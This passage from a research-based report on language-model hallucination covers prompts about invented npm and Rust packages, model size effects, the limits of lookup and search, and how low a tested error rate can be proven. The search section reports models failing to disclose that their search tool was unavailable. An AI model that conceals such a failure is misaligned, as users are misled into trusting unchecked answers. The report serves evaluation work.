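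Of the 270 prompts, 33 fooled at least 16 models, including ten of the twelve about nonexistent npm packages and six of the ten about nonexistent packages for the language Rust. Eleven prompts fooled every model, and ten fooled none.

Chance cannot explain this agreement. If each model had failed at its own average rate, independently of the others, the probability of 16 or more failing on a given prompt would have been about 0.02%. The expected number of such prompts among the 270 would then be 0.05, but the actual number was 33. Asking a second model to check the first therefore offers little protection on these prompts, because the second model will probably accept the invented package too.

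The prompt explains 34% of the variance and the model explains 15%, which leads to the same conclusion. The remaining half comes from combinations of prompt and model and from chance. The study cannot separate these two sources because it drew one response per prompt from each model.

The requests for invented packages are ordinary sentences that work on models from many developers, unlike the fragile gibberish that Cherepanova and Zou found by automated search. These requests do not make a model produce a particular falsehood, so they provide little evidence about the elicitation claim. But they show that $h(c)$ can be close to 1 on prompts that a user might well send.

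The models fabricated code less often when a request had a visible flaw. They did so for 14% of misspelled names of real packages, compared with 94% of correctly spelled names of invented npm packages. To recognize that a plausible name is invented, a model needs a reliable record of the names that exist. Guo and Li's theorem implies that a model with too little memory to store this record will mistake some nonexistent names for real ones.

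Larger models did much better on theoretical impossibilities than on invented names:

| Parameters | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible inventions of all kinds | npm and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

The size groups also differ in age, training and numerical precision, so a comparison within one family is more informative. OpenAI's gpt-oss models with 20 and 120 billion parameters both hallucinated on 46% of the impossible requests. DeepSeek-V3.2, with 671 billion parameters, accepted all 22 invented npm and Rust packages. MiniMax-M3 accepted only half of them, but it reached its 16,384-token limit without answering on 28 of the 361 prompts. Raising the limit to 131,072 tokens still left five of the 28 without an answer.

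The wording of a request may also affect the hallucination rate. Requests that began "For our internal docs, write a short example" led to hallucination 64% of the time, and those that began "I'm learning" 43% of the time. Each prompt had only one opening, so some of the 21-point gap may come from differences between the tasks.

*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) provides clearer evidence that a false premise can make a model give a wrong answer when it can produce the right one. The study used images in which a model could count the objects correctly, and prompts that asked it to describe too many, such as four waterlilies in a picture of three. Three models with 7 billion parameters repeated the false number 43 to 64% of the time. Disabling three to ten attention heads, the units that make up a model's attention layers, cut this to 1 to 10%. The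 models therefore had the right number available and copied the wrong one from the prompt. These models are small and old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots.

In *Refusing the Impossible*, the models wrongly refused only one of 1,547 solvable tasks, so none of them was too cautious, and refusing more often would have done little harm. The study does not cover GPT-6 Astra or any other closed model, and those may refuse more often.

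### Search and retrieval

Retrieval made a small model more accurate in Shi and colleagues' experiment with invented facts. None of the tests of released models here ran the same model with and without search, so how much retrieval helps those models is unknown. *Refusing the Impossible* does let us estimate how much one simple kind of lookup would help, which is checking every package and function name in the code against a list of those that exist.

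The researchers sorted the hallucinations by where they would be detected. In 47% of them, the code installed, imported or called something that does not exist, which a lookup can detect. At best, a lookup would catch every such case among the impossible requests and reduce the hallucination rate from 54% to about 29%. It would miss errors such as MiniMax-M2.7's recommendation of a package called pywfm for reading oscilloscope files, because a package of that name exists but does something unrelated. A lookup would also approve an invented name that an attacker had already registered.

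Another 43% of the hallucinations used only real code but made a false claim about it in a comment, a function name or the explanation. When the request was theoretically impossible, 80% of the hallucinations were of this kind, and a lookup could detect only 4%. Searching for the relevant theorem might help with those requests, but the study did not test this.

Some errors occur even though the model has all the information it needs. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the example of a user who wants to go to a car wash 50 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to get there too. On 500 everyday choices of this kind, without tools, *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports these error rates:

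| Model family | Errors |
|---|---|
| Gemini | 3.6% |
| GPT | 8.8% |
| Claude | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek | 36.4% |

The models had to choose one of two options, so they could not abstain. The prompt contains the deciding fact, so a search engine would add little. On 2,925 questions that required models to tell similar scientists apart, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. Search could supply facts for these questions, but models made many of the errors even when they correctly answered separate questions about those facts.

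Search also creates a new way to mislead users. If the search tool fails and the response doesn't say so, users may assume that the answer rests on a search and have little reason to check it. OpenAI gave models tasks that would normally require a search while the search tool was unavailable, and checked whether the final response said that the tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to disclose this ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

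### How low a rate a test can establish

Every rate in these tests is an average over prompts the testers chose. The thousands of prompts used to test GPT-5.2 come closest to ordinary use. Artificial Analysis used hard questions, and *Refusing the Impossible* used requests that cannot succeed. The 17 models it tested hallucinated on 5% of the solvable tasks and on 94% of the requests for invented npm packages. For the same models, the average rate would be 5.9% if such requests made up 1% of what programmers ask and solvable tasks the rest, and 13.9% if they made up 10%.

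Test questions can also leak into training data, which makes a model look better than it is. Artificial Analysis found little sign of this in the new version of its test. Across 86 models, the average net score on public questions was within 0.2 points of the average on private ones.

Graders also make mistakes. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Claude Opus 4.6 graded the responses and agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 138. However, it classified five of the 52 responses that the human labels marked correct as hallucinations. A grader with that error rate would report a hallucination rate of about 10% for a perfect model, so some of the 5% on solvable tasks may be grader error. Published results can contain simpler faults. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Claude 4.1 Opus as giving no wrong answers, although the company had reported at launch that the model was wrong almost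 as often as it was right.

Even a perfect grader could not confirm an arbitrarily low rate from a limited number of questions. If a model's true hallucination rate is $p$, the probability that it makes no errors on $n$ independent questions is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that remains plausible at the usual 95% confidence level makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

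Four of the 17 models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, made no hallucinations on the 91 solvable programming tasks. By the rule of three, their true rate on such tasks could still be as high as 3.3%. The rule assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the prompts of interest, so this limit doesn't apply to other kinds of prompts. DeepSeek-V3.2 hallucinated on 53% of the impossible requests.

Answering all 3,000 questions of the new recall test without an error would establish only that a model's error rate on similar questions is below about 0.1%. To show that a model hallucinates on fewer than one prompt in a million, testers would need about three million error-free responses to prompts drawn at random from real use, and a grader that almost never misses an error.
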